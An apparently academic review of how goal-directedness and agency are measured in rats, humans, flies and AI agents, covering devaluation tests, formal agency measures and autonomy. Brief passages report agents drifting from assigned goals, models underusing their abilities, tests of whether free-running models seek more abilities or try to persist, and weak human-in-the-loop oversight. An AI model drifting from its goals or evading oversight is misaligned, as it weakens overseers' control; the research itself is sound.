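Contingency degradation tests give similar results. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* reports three experiments in which people practised for up to three days. When pressing stopped earning rewards and began to make them less likely, the overtrained group reduced their pressing as much as the others did.

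People do form habits, but goal-directed control can override them. In *forced-response* tasks, which demand an answer almost immediately, people make the practised response even though it is now wrong. With more time to prepare, the same people choose correctly. A failed devaluation test is therefore ambiguous. De Wit and colleagues think that when people with compulsive disorders fail one, the reason may be weak goal-directed control rather than unusually strong habits.

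These results don't show that rats are more habit-bound than people. Three days of key pressing is little training, and people can be told that a reward has changed, while rats have to find out by tasting it.

### The two-step task

Devaluation gives one measurement after a single change. In *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) designed a task that separates the two kinds of control repeatedly. A player first picks one of two options, say left or right. Left leads to a green screen 70% of the time and otherwise to a yellow one, and right does the reverse. On the second screen, the player picks again and may win some money. The chances of winning drift throughout the game, so the player has to keep learning.

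The informative trials are those on which something unusual happens. Suppose the player picks left, lands on yellow by the rarer route, and wins. A model-free player becomes more likely to pick left again, because left has just paid. A model-based player sees that yellow is now the good screen and that right usually leads there. If yellow is worth 0.7 and green 0.4, then

$$\text{left} = 0.7 \times 0.4 + 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.49, \qquad \text{right} = 0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.61,$$

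so the player should switch. Daw and colleagues found both influences in people's choices. According to *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), overloading people's working memory weakens the model-based influence and strengthens the other.

The task has two weaknesses. Simulations in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* show that model-based planning earns no more than model-free choice in the original version, so researchers have to infer how a player chooses from the pattern of repeats and switches, not from the player's winnings. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* raises another explanation for the part of the pattern that looks model-free. A person might learn "left, then the upper picture" as a single unit and repeat the whole unit after a win.

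### Looking inside a trained network

A simple program's code is enough to tell whether it will respond to devaluation, without a behavioural test. A program that keeps only a table of action values will not respond, while one that searches a model using up-to-date rewards will.

The code of a neural network tells us much less about how the network chooses, because it mostly describes how the network learned. A network that learned by a model-free method does not necessarily choose by looking up a stored value. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) considers programs that can take "thought actions", which change only their internal state, before they act on the world. Such thinking can amount to improving a plan before carrying it out, and under some conditions training on reward alone will favour it.

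In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) examined the internal workings of a small network of the type that language models use. They trained it on many simulated mazes, then gave it a record of someone wandering through a new one and asked for the best move from a given spot. Its weights stayed fixed, so it could learn about the new maze only from the record. In open grids, it performed almost perfectly when the record included a single visit to the reward. It also took shortcuts in over 60% of test runs, compared with 2% for random moves.

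The network does not seem to have used model-based planning, although one would probably call it that from behaviour alone. A planner should use the steps between its position and the goal, but blocking the network's access to those steps when it chose did not harm its performance. It also did not seem to follow a stored value. In branching mazes, researchers could read reliable values from its internal activity only within two or three steps of the reward. In open grids, it apparently worked out the direction of the goal and moved that way. In branching mazes, it marked the remembered moves that lay on the path to the reward, and otherwise headed back towards the entrance.

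Fang and Rajan conclude that the method is neither model-free nor model-based in the standard sense. But marking the path in advance is arguably a kind of planning, done while reading the record instead of at the moment of choice. Their evidence rules out a search at decision time more clearly than planning altogether. The experiment also never changed the reward's value, so it isn't a devaluation test.

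### Testing agents and language models

Researchers have given trained programs tests designed for animals. *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022) describes an artificial agent that chose between a "lever" and "leisure", with 100 to 2,000 trials of initial training. The lever then stopped giving a reward, and the agent had 750 more trials before the experimenters measured its choices. The agent kept learning during these trials, so even a purely habitual agent could have changed its behaviour. The test therefore measures how fast an agent relearns, whereas the test on rats is done without rewards to exclude relearning.

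There doesn't appear to be a sound published devaluation test of a language model, though several experiments come close. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) showed language models their earlier answers with a score for each, and the next answers improved. However, a learner that just repeats whatever scored well would improve too. The goal drift experiment in *Technical Report* (2025) looks more like overtraining. Language-model agents worked towards one goal and then had to switch to another, and the longer the first phase lasted, the further they strayed from the goal they were supposed to pursue. But the experiment changed the agents' instructions rather than reducing the value of a learned action's outcome.

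*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) bears on whether $V(o)$ affects what a model does. Models often worked no better for outcomes they said they preferred, but they did worse when the prompt attached a harmful consequence to the work. The resulting work won only 40.5% of comparisons with work done under a neutral prompt, where 50% would mean no effect. However, developers had probably trained the models to avoid the harmful causes chosen for the study, so the models may have been reacting to the wording without weighing the consequences of their work.

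Language models have also played the two-step task. *CogBench* (2024) used a suitable measure, the effect of the last trial's second screen and reward on the next choice, but the models it tested are long out of date. *S1CogBench* (Hou, 2026) uses average reward as its main score. Nine models, most of them small and several built to make quick decisions, earned between 0.49 and 0.55, while random choice earns 0.50. Since planning doesn't increase reward in the original task, these scores can't show which kind of control the models used.

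One of them, Minitaur, chose the same option on all 800 trials of a different task in which the better option kept changing. The probability it gave that option varied between 0.56 and 0.93, but Hou's rule was to always take the more likely option. The resulting choices look like an extreme habit, but they don't show what, if anything, the model learned from the feedback.

A third group of results concerns how well models predict people's choices. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026), training on human data reduced models' prediction error on one two-step dataset from about 0.54 to 0.47, where guessing gives 0.69. A model can predict people's mixture of habit and planning without choosing that way itself. If it plays the game and reproduces the human pattern, it may only be imitating the players in its training data.

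A better test would not be hard to build. An agent could learn by trial that one invented command earns red tokens and another earns blue ones, while green tokens arrive without any command. The experimenter would then announce in a separate message that the red tokens are now worthless, or, in a control condition, that the green ones are. The agent would then choose between the two commands without feedback. The experimenter should first check that the agent can learn the task.

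A capable model would probably pass if all its practice took place in one conversation, because that conversation would contain both the past results and the new value. It is much less clear whether the model would pass if a developer had first trained the command into its weights over thousands of episodes, which would be more like overtraining a rat.

### Degree or mechanism?

Habitual and goal-directed control differ in mechanism. Habitual control uses a single number for each action, while goal-directed control represents outcomes separately from their values, and no value of $\alpha$ turns habitual control into goal-directed control. A formal score of how well some goal predicts behaviour might not distinguish the two as long as the outcomes keep their value.

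People and rats seem to have both, however, and the balance can shift by degrees. Suppose a rat gives weight $w$ to the computed value and $1-w$ to the stored one:

$$\text{value of } a = w \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\,V(o) + (1-w)\,Q(a).$$

Once the food is worthless, the lever is worth $8(1-w)$ and the chain is still worth 5.4, so the rat switches to the chain when $w$ is above 0.325. A rat with a weight of 0.30 presses the lever, and one with a weight of 0.35 pulls the chain. A devaluation test would make them look like two kinds of agent, although they have the same two systems in nearly the same proportions. In people, time pressure and memory load both seem to shift the balance between the systems. So if a person passes a test that a rat fails, the difference is best treated as one of degree, unless there is separate evidence that the rat lacks one of the systems.

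A program that has only a table of action values differs in kind from both. Fang and Rajan's network is harder to classify. It navigates to a reward as flexibly as a planner would, but its method fits neither formula, so it differs in kind from a textbook planner. It may differ less from a rat, because when it chose a move, it drew mainly on memories of places near its own position and near the goal, and researchers have recorded similar patterns in the hippocampus of animals deciding where to go.

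## Measuring goal-directedness from behaviour

Anyone watching Fang and Rajan's network would think it was trying to reach the reward, whatever its method. Researchers could apply a measure based only on behaviour to that network, a rat and perhaps a bacterium without first settling how each works. Several such measures exist, and most start from the test that Dung took from Dennett, which is whether ascribing a goal to a system helps predict what it does.

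### The intentional stance

Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting how something will behave. From the *physical stance*, we use the laws of physics and what we know about the thing's make-up. From the *design stance*, we ask how it is designed and what it is for. From the *intentional stance*, we treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and predict that it will do what it believes will satisfy its desires.

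*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws directly predict the parabola that a falling stone follows, while the claim that the stone wants to reach the ground would need a further explanation for that path. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "switch the heating on when the room is too cold" is about as simple as the goal "keep the room near the set temperature". The network that proposes moves for AlphaGo is a much better candidate for having a goal, because a mechanical description of it would consist mostly of a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a lot.

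On this view, whether something has a goal seems to depend partly on who is predicting. An observer who could calculate the motion of every atom in a rat could predict its behaviour without mentioning food. Dung replies that the pattern is still there in the rat's behaviour whether or not anyone uses it. Writing the idea as a formula makes the disagreement more precise, because one has to state which explanations one is comparing.

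### Agent or device?

Orseau and colleagues compare two explanations of a system's actions. A *device* follows rules that link what it senses to what it does. An *agent* does whatever best serves some goal, apart from occasional mistakes. For each explanation, one calculates how probable it makes the observed sequence of actions $y$, averaging over all the rules or goals under consideration. If the two explanations start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

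$$P(\text{agent} \mid y) = \frac{P(y \mid \text{agent})}{P(y \mid \text{agent}) + P(y \mid \text{device})}.$$

They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The possible goals were the four balloons, and a device could react only to the square in front of it and its own last move. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, its path had a probability of $e^{-11.31}$ under the agent explanation and $e^{-18.16}$ under the device explanation. That is a ratio of about 940 to 1, so the probability that it was an agent was 99.9%. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the device explanation was much more probable. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough, still counted as an agent.

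The result can depend on which goals are on the list. One triangle headed for a balloon, turned back and went to another. The device explanation did better than any agent with a single fixed goal, but worse than an agent that could switch goals. Another triangle turned whenever it met a wall, and was classified as a device. However, "avoid walls" wasn't among the four goals, so that explanation wasn't tested.

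### Would it act differently if its actions did something else?

Orseau's test is based only on what a system actually did. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that the test could mistake a lucky accident for agency, for example when a rock happens to be the right size to block a pipe. They define an agent as a system that would change its *policy*, its rule for choosing actions, if its actions had different effects. By this definition the rock isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

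Their example is an imaginary mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chooses with probability $p = 0.75$ and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability $q = 0.9$ and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70,$$

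compared with 0.30 if it chooses left. Suppose an experimenter changes $q$ to 0.1 and gives the mouse a chance to learn this. Choosing right now succeeds only 30% of the time, so a mouse that wants cheese should switch to left. It should also switch if $q$ stays at 0.9 but the ice usually carries it the wrong way, with $p = 0.25$. If both things change together, right is the better choice again.

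The test can also separate what the mouse wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means. If the experimenter makes the chance of cheese the same wherever the mouse ends up, the mouse should stop reacting to changes in the ice, because its position mattered only for getting the cheese.

A thermostat fails the test because, if someone replaced its heater with a cooler, it would still switch the cooler on in a cold room. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler, so the thermostat and its design process together do count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues say that for most programs that learn from reward and are then frozen, the training process is likewise an agent but the finished program isn't. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them. This may also be true of a bacterium's inherited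 reflexes, which evolution created.

Contingency degradation is an existing animal experiment of this kind. But Kenton and colleagues let the mouse learn over repeated trials and measure its behaviour once it has settled. Unlike the devaluation test, their test doesn't rule out relearning, so even a purely habitual animal would have time to adjust and pass.

### A score in nats

The causal test gives a yes-or-no answer. To capture differences of degree, *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines *maximum entropy goal-directedness* as how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a particular goal than by assuming that it chooses at random.

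A goal predicts nothing by itself, because we also need to know how competent the system is. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of success the system could achieve. For each level, they take the most random behaviour that would achieve it, which avoids assuming anything else about the system. (Entropy is a measure of randomness, hence the name.)

Take a single choice in which right is worth 1 and left is worth 0, and a system that chooses right 90% of the time. The calculation has four steps:

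1. Write down what the goal predicts at each level of competence $\beta$, which is $P(\text{right}) = e^{\beta}/(e^{\beta}+1)$. When $\beta$ is 0, this is a coin toss.
2. Choose the $\beta$ that best predicts the system. Here it is $\ln 9$, or about 2.2, which makes the predicted probability of right 0.9.
3. Average the logarithm of the probability that this prediction gave to each choice: $0.9 \ln 0.9 + 0.1 \ln 0.1 = -0.325$.
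4. Subtract the corresponding figure for a coin toss, which is $\ln 0.5 = -\ln 2$.

The score is therefore $\ln 2 - 0.325$, or about 0.37 nats. (A nat is a unit of information, equal to about 1.44 bits.)

| How often the system chooses right | Score in nats |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.37 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 100% | 0.69 |

A system that nearly always avoids the better option scores as high as one that nearly always takes it. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because failing so consistently is also unlikely to be an accident, but they note that the score could be made negative in such cases.

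The sign would matter in a devaluation test. Suppose two rats press a lever for food 90% of the time and pull a chain the other 10%, one out of habit and the other because it wants the food. Both score 0.37 for the goal of getting food, with or without the sign. Then the food becomes worthless, so the chain is now worth 1 and the lever 0. The goal-directed rat switches to pulling the chain 90% of the time and scores 0.37 for the new goal. The habitual rat keeps pressing the lever 90% of the time, which scores −0.37 with the sign but 0.37 without it.

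Scores also grow with the number of choices. Ten choices like the one above, at 90% each, score about 3.7, while one perfect choice scores 0.69. A rat that made those ten choices could therefore look more goal-directed than a person who was observed making only the perfect one. Dividing each score by the highest possible score would correct this, giving the rat 0.53 and the person 1. But the highest possible score depends on how finely the researcher divides up the actions, and there is no obvious way to divide a bacterium's swimming and a coding agent's commands equally finely.

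An agent can pursue its goal optimally and still score low if the goal is easy to achieve. MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on programs in a simulated grid with a cliff and gusts of wind. A program that behaved optimally scored 37.8 when the goal was a single square, but only 16.8 when any of three squares would do. More ways of behaving succeed when the goal is easy, so success is weaker evidence that the program was aiming at it. Similarly, a bacterium surrounded by food would score close to zero for the goal of reaching food.

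### Using the abilities one has

A low score can also mean that a system tried and wasn't good enough. To separate effort from ability, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, asked how fully a model uses its abilities towards a goal it has been given. They compare its average result with two others, the result of acting at random and the result it should get if it used its abilities fully:

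$$\text{GD} = \frac{\text{actual} - \text{random}}{\text{full ability} - \text{random}}$$

In one task, a model was given three to five simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high, and had to build the tallest tower it could from two of them. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but each measurement was typically off by about 10%. In a separate test, it only had to estimate the height of one block. The researchers used its errors in that test to simulate how tall its towers would be if it measured equally carefully in the main task. In an invented example, random towers average 15 cm, the simulation predicts 17 cm and the model's towers average 16.5 cm. The model's towers are 1.5 cm taller than random ones, and the simulation predicts 2 cm, so GD is 1.5/2, or 0.75. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if its towers are as tall as the simulation predicts.

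Three other tasks involved dividing the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In the first, the model only had to state its answer. In the second, it had to build the towers while 20% of its actions went wrong and passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupted it. In the third, it also had to measure the blocks first. The researchers tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs per task.

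No model appeared to use its abilities fully in the two tasks that required measuring. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their shortfall was small enough that it could be due to chance. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was only one step in a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and started building without doing so. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score measures something fairly stable about them. Telling one model to "really go for it" reduced its shortfall but didn't eliminate it.

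These models are old, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones. The method also assumes that a model tries its hardest on the small tasks, and it counts only the goal in the prompt. But Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that developers may have trained the models to keep answers short and finish promptly. A model that measures each block once may be pursuing those goals quite efficiently.

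In 2026, Arghal and colleagues examined both a model's behaviour and its internals. Their grid-world agent, GPT-OSS-20B, did about equally well when they rotated or reflected a grid or swapped the start and the goal, so it wasn't just favouring certain directions. When the grid contained a useless key, 75% of the agent's wrong moves went towards the key. Those moves are errors if reaching the exit is the only goal considered, but they look like pursuit of a second goal if collecting keys is also considered.

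The researchers then trained small programs to decode the model's internal activity, and recovered a rough map of the grid with the approximate positions of the agent and the goal. The agent's moves broadly fitted that map, so some wrong turns may have been sensible moves based on an inaccurate map. Those turns would have counted against the agent if its moves had been compared with the best possible route.

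### Whose boundary, and whose goals?

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that such choices are unavoidable. They divide Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions into four: boundary, source of action, goal and adaptation. Whether a system meets each condition depends on a prior decision, and these decisions together make up a *reference frame*.

To apply the first condition, one has to decide where the system ends. A stick in a person's hand can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. The same goes for an AI agent's harness. What counts as the source of an action also depends on which causes one includes in the model.

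Behaviour constrains goals even less. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees perfectly achieves the goal of doing so. Any behaviour is consistent with a reward of zero for everything.

Whether a system adapts depends on what counts as a change. A fixed rule can be called adaptive because its outputs vary with its inputs, or non-adaptive because the rule itself stays the same. This affects how Kenton's test applies to language models. Suppose someone tells a model that the command "left" now moves it right, and the model starts using the other command. The model passes if the message counts as informing it about the change. It fails if its frozen weights are the whole policy and the message is just another input, because its policy hasn't changed.

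Abel and colleagues give a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof for later, but the dependence is hard to deny. MacDermott and colleagues point out that Kenton's method can find an agent or no agent in essentially the same model of a mouse, depending on whether the modeller labels some variables as "mechanisms". The score that MacDermott and colleagues propose has a similar problem. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does, so it would be pointless to score a language model for the goal of producing its own text.

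Abel and colleagues also call the choice of frame arbitrary, which seems too strong. Speed depends on a frame of reference too, but people who use the same frame get the same answer, and some frames are much more useful than others. Attributing a goal to the broken thermostat predicts nothing beyond what we can predict from knowing it is stuck at 20 degrees, which is a good reason to reject that attribution. Abel and colleagues mention usefulness as one possible criterion for choosing a frame, but don't settle on one.

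The papers that introduced the three measures don't apply them to animal data, and the mice they discuss are hypothetical. Maximum entropy goal-directedness would be the easiest to try, but the researcher would need to work out how other ways of behaving would have turned out, as well as record what the animal did. This is easy in a maze but hard for a bacterium in a pond. De Cothi and colleagues' maze would be a good place to start, because rats, people and programs have all navigated it. A researcher couldn't tell from a single score how each one chooses its route, so comparing scores from just before and just after a familiar route closes would be more informative. A model-free learner's score should drop sharply, while a planner's should soon recover.

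## Who starts the action, who helps and who sets the goal

A system can pursue a goal effectively even if someone else switched it on, helped it and chose the goal. People use "autonomy" for independence in any of these three respects. Dung uses it for starting one's own activity and relying on what one has learned, and treats acting without help as a separate dimension, efficacy. Many philosophers reserve the word for agents who choose their own goals. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, call the more modest kind machine autonomy. A driverless car has it, unlike a remote-controlled car, because it finds its own way through traffic, even though it doesn't choose its destination.

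The table gives a typical answer on each point for five systems.

| | Who starts the activity? | Who helps to carry it out? | Where does the goal come from? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | The fly | Nobody | Mostly inheritance |
| Adult human | The person | Often other people | Inheritance, upbringing and the person's own choices |
| Person with locked-in syndrome | The person | Other people, with nearly everything | The same sources |
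| Chatbot | A user | The user, who acts on the answer | The user and the developer |
| Coding agent | A user | Sometimes a supervisor | The user, though the agent adds sub-goals |

### Starting

A fly that turns in mid-air may be responding to something it saw, so Maye, Hsieh and colleagues (2007), in *Order in Spontaneous Behavior*, tested what flies do when there is nothing to respond to. They glued each fruit fly to a hook and suspended it inside a cylinder, where it could beat its wings and try to turn but stayed in place. A sensor recorded its turning force for 30 minutes. Thirteen flies were in a plain white, evenly lit cylinder, so their view stayed the same whatever they did. Two comparison groups of 13 flies each could rotate the wall around them by trying to turn. One group's wall had a single black stripe, and the other's had an even pattern.

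All three groups produced sudden bursts of turning force, which in free flight would have been sharp turns. The simplest explanation is noise in the nervous system. If the bursts came at random at a steady average rate, the number of gaps of length $t$ between them would fall exponentially as $t$ increased, so long gaps would be very rare. The flies produced too many long gaps for that. In the empty arena, the number of gaps roughly followed a power law,

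$$N(t) \propto t^{-\mu},$$

with $\mu$ between 1 and 3. Suppose the average gap is one second. On the exponential pattern, gaps of 20 seconds are about 22,000 times rarer than gaps of 10 seconds. On a power law with $\mu = 2$, they are only four times rarer.

A random process whose average rate also varies at random can produce the same distribution, so Maye and colleagues tested whether the order of each fly's gaps mattered by shuffling them. Shuffling usually changed a statistic that depends on order, which suggests that the timing of a turn depended partly on earlier turns. The researchers also used part of each record to forecast the rest. Nonlinear models, in which a small cause can have a large effect, forecast better than linear ones. Tiny differences in the state of a fly's brain may therefore grow into large differences in behaviour, as small differences do in the weather.

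Maye and colleagues conclude that the fly's brain contains an *initiator*, circuits that generate behaviour without a stimulus. These circuits may follow fixed rules even though nobody can predict exactly what the fly will do. Unpredictability is useful to a fly that is being chased. A male house fly chasing a female follows her with a lag of only about 30 milliseconds when she turns, and he would catch her more easily if he could predict her turns.

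This is good evidence that the turns weren't reactions to changes in what the flies saw, but it doesn't show that a fly decides to turn. The flies were also stuck to hooks, so they weren't free of all stimulation. Maye and colleagues assume that the flies were trying to escape. If so, the timing of each turn came from inside the fly, but the flies were turning because the experimenters had restrained them.

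Later work supports the main finding. *Approximations of algorithmic and structural complexity validate cognitive-behavioral experimental results* reanalyses the same data and also describes the flies' behaviour without stimuli as low in randomness. In *Evidence for a pervasive ‘idling-mode’ activity template in flying and pedestrian insects*, Reynolds, Jones and colleagues (2015) present their results as evidence of a shared pattern of spontaneous movement in honeybees and several species of moth. Humans also start things unprompted. Maye and colleagues note that the human brain spends most of its energy on internal activity, and that one network seems to produce thoughts unrelated to any stimulus.

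A chatbot does nothing until a message arrives, but a timer could easily send it one every minute. Other programs run without prompting. Maye and colleagues compared their flies with a simple simulation in which one unit activated two others, which produced left and right turns. The simulation kept turning without any input, but when they adjusted it to resemble a fly's behavior, its output lost the nonlinear pattern they had found in real flies.

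With an AI agent, we also have to distinguish starting a job from starting a step. A user starts a coding agent's job, but after that the agent opens files and runs tests without waiting for anyone to ask.

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, took the job away as well. As soon as a language model finished a reply, the software ran it again with a record of everything so far. The instructions told the model that it had no external task and could do what it wanted. It could store notes and send messages to a human operator, who normally spoke only when spoken to. Szeider ran six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI three times each, for ten cycles per run. Each of the 18 runs settled into one of three patterns:

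- In seven runs, the model gave itself a project. In one of them, OpenAI's o3 studied how ants find routes and invented an algorithm in which simulated ants can also leave a repellent trail. It wrote a program to test the idea, then looked for bugs by working through the code, since it couldn't run it.
- In four runs, the model did experiments on itself. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted the first thing it would do in the next cycle and got it wrong, so it tried predicting only the type of action.
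- In seven runs, the model wrote philosophy about its own nature. Claude Opus 4.1 began one run with the ship of Theseus, the old puzzle about whether a ship remains the same ship once every plank is new.

GPT-5 and o3 worked on projects in all six of their runs, and Opus 4.1 turned to philosophy in all three of its runs. If each run were equally likely to follow any of the three patterns, the chance that at least three of the six models would follow the same pattern in all their runs would be about 2%. The consistency is less impressive than that number suggests, because Szeider drew up the patterns from the same 18 runs and used settings that limit how much a model's output varies.

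The runs weren't quite free of a task, either. The instructions also described the model as designed for "continuous exploration" and told it to choose what to explore, so a model that explored was following instructions. The software started every cycle, and the model couldn't skip a cycle or choose when it began. In the flies, by contrast, the timing came from inside the animal. But nobody asked o3 for an algorithm about ants. Szeider thinks training on human text explains these patterns better than self-awareness does. That is probably right, but the choice of project is still as much the model's own as a choice of hobby is a person's, since that also depends on what the person has read and seen.

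No model requested more abilities or took steps to keep running after its session ended. Ten cycles with a notebook and a message box is a weak test of either behavior, and the models were from 2025.

A language model without any surrounding software cannot start an action, so in this respect it differs in kind from a fly. Most of the difference disappears if we count the loop that keeps running the model as part of the system. An animal has something like this loop too, since its brain stays active for as long as it lives.

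### Carrying out

Dung labels the levels of efficacy by the human's role. At the lowest level, a human is *in the loop*, like a driver following directions from a navigation app. At the middle level, the human is *on the loop* and only supervises. At the highest level, the system needs neither help nor monitoring.

Locked-in syndrome is the hard case for this scale, which puts people who can move only their eyes at the bottom. Paraplegia doesn't lower the score in the same way, because people with paraplegia can still act on the world directly in many ways. Suppose someone with locked-in syndrome gets a computer that tracks eye movements and uses it to send emails and switch on the lights without another person's help. Their efficacy has risen, although their mind and body haven't changed. The score therefore applies to a person with certain equipment, just as an AI agent's score applies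 to a model with a certain harness.

Efficacy also differs from influence. A company director may change far more of the world than any employee, but almost entirely through the employees' work. Someone with locked-in syndrome can run a household or write a book with an assistant's help. A chatbot whose advice millions of people follow may have a great deal of influence, but it has no efficacy on Dung's scale because its users make all the changes. A low score means only that other people could withhold their help.

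Supervisors who are able to reject or correct an AI system's actions may not be paying attention. According to Facal, participants at the May 2026 symposium doubted that a human in the loop is much of a safeguard once users have learned to defer to a system that is right most of the time. Someone who approves a hundred actions an hour without reading them is officially in control but contributes very little. A researcher who wants to score efficacy should therefore count how often supervisors reject or correct an action, not just check whether they can.

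Recent AI agents fall somewhere between the middle level and the top one. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) reports that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks by OpenAI's agents still needed human intervention. (How long a task an agent can complete is partly a matter of planning.) This figure covers only the successes. If a share $s$ of all attempts succeed, and people intervene in a share $h$ of those, then the share that succeed without help is

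$$s(1-h).$$

With $h$ above 0.5, that is less than half of $s$. In a made-up example where 80% of attempts succeeded, fewer than 40% would succeed unaided. Employees also ask colleagues for help, so without a matching figure for them, it is hard to say how far this falls short of human performance.

How much help a system gets can also vary from one decision to the next. Chai and Railton point out that a driverless car must sometimes react too quickly to consult a human controller. A person might supervise the car's choice of route but be unable to help when a child runs into the road.

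Dung puts animals at the highest level of efficacy. That fits most wild adults, but a kitten needs its mother, and an indoor cat needs someone to feed it. Humans depend on one another for almost everything they eat and use. So the differences in efficacy between humans, animals and AI agents seem to be mostly differences in degree, and they depend as much on the agent's surroundings as on the agent itself.

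### Setting goals

People still set most of the goals that AI agents pursue. A passenger tells a driverless car where to go and an engineer tells a coding agent what to build. As Chai and Railton describe it, such systems are free only to form sub-goals and carry out plans. Some philosophers and biologists see a deeper difference here. They think that an organism has goals of its own because it must keep itself alive. The argument runs roughly as follows:

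1. An organism exists only as long as its own activity keeps maintaining it.
2. Some outcomes are therefore good or bad for the organism itself, whatever anyone else wants from it.
3. A system has goals of its own only if outcomes can be good or bad for it in this way.
4. Present AI systems don't maintain themselves.
5. So present AI systems have no goals of their own, and in this respect they differ in kind from organisms.

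This is often called the *organisational* argument, because it starts from how an organism's parts depend on one another. In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) contrast organisms with artefacts such as hammers and thermostats, which get their function from a user or designer. In an organism, each process helps maintain the whole that allows that process to continue. For example, a cell makes the enzymes that keep it going. They cite a 2024 paper by Johannes Jaeger and colleagues in connection with the idea that this organisation lets a living system tell what is relevant to it from what isn't.

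In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde made self-maintenance a condition of agency. Barandiaran applied this condition to language models at the May 2026 symposium. By Facal's account, he argued that these models lack the self-maintaining organisation that makes outcomes matter to an organism, and suggested calling them intelligence without agency. Formosa and colleagues similarly contrast a bacterium, which keeps adjusting to survive, with machine-learning systems, which optimise an objective that someone specified in advance.

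The claims about organisms and present AI systems seem right. A bacterium that stops feeding eventually falls apart, while a model's weights stay unchanged on disk whether its answers are good or bad. Developers do retire models that perform badly, but then the developers are doing the maintaining. The disputed claim is that a goal can be a system's own only if it derives from self-maintenance.

Many goals work against survival. A honeybee usually dies after stinging a mammal, and a person on hunger strike refuses food for a cause. Someone who thinks goals depend on self-maintenance could say that the bee is maintaining its colony and the hunger striker is maintaining an identity. But then the thing maintained doesn't have to be a living body, and it is less clear why an AI agent couldn't have something to maintain too, such as a role or a piece of software.

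A common reply is that humans didn't choose their most basic goals either. We got hunger from evolution and much of the rest from parents and teachers. Sebo warned the symposium against holding AI systems to a stricter standard than humans, who also remain shaped by biology and upbringing. This reply works well against dismissing an AI system's goals just because they came from outside. It is weaker against the organisational argument, which is about how a system keeps going now, since eating keeps a person alive even though hunger came from evolution.

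Formosa and colleagues think upbringing counts against AI systems too. They compare these systems to people who grew up under severe oppression, because training imposes values that the systems can't critically revise. But a child with kind parents also gets values from other people. The difference is presumably that the child can later question them, so this objection depends much more on whether AI systems can assess their values than on where the values came from.

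Engineers can also give a machine needs. Let $x$ be the charge in a robot's battery and $x^*$ the charge it ought to have. One can define the robot's need as

$$D = (x^* - x)^2$$

and reward each action by the amount it reduces $D$. Suppose $x^*$ is 80% and the battery has fallen to 40%. Charging to 60% reduces the need from 0.16 to 0.04, which gives a reward of 0.12. Going on to 80% adds only 0.04. Like an animal that has nearly eaten its fill, the robot has less to gain from the last part of the meal.

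A defender of the organisational argument will say that the engineer chose the 80%, and that a robot with a flat battery can start again next year, whereas a starved bacterium can't. López-Díaz and Gershenson require a system to regenerate the conditions of its own existence and to be at risk of failing. A battery gauge doesn't meet that requirement, but a robot that had to keep rebuilding its own parts might. They also say that internal purposes of this kind aren't enough to distinguish every organism from every possible machine. If the argument works, it shows that organisms differ in kind from current AI systems, though engineers might be able to remove that difference.

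Self-maintenance may not be enough for agency. López-Díaz and Gershenson point out that a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all settle into a stable state, so having one doesn't make something an agent. They consider the 2009 definition by Barandiaran and colleagues too permissive in this way, which seems a little unfair because that definition also requires an agent to regulate its activity by a norm. For López-Díaz and Gershenson, agency begins when a self-maintaining system also anticipates possible futures and adjusts how it interacts with its surroundings.

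Dung objects to any account that rules out artificial agents from the start. Such an account would imply that an AI system wasn't an agent even if it behaved and functioned exactly like a human, which is hard to believe. If agency does need a biological origin, that would have to be discovered empirically. The objection works well against a view Marion Korosec-Serfaty presented at the symposium, that natural beings have an internal source of purpose and artefacts get their purposes from outside. If the difference depends on how a thing came to exist, then a perfect artificial copy of a bacterium would have no purposes of its own, even though it did everything the original does. But someone who accepts the organisational argument can count the copy as an agent, because it would maintain itself.

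The organisational argument is more convincing about what it takes for an outcome to *matter to* a system than about what it takes for a system to have a goal. A chess program has the goal of winning in the minimal sense, whether or not winning is good for it.
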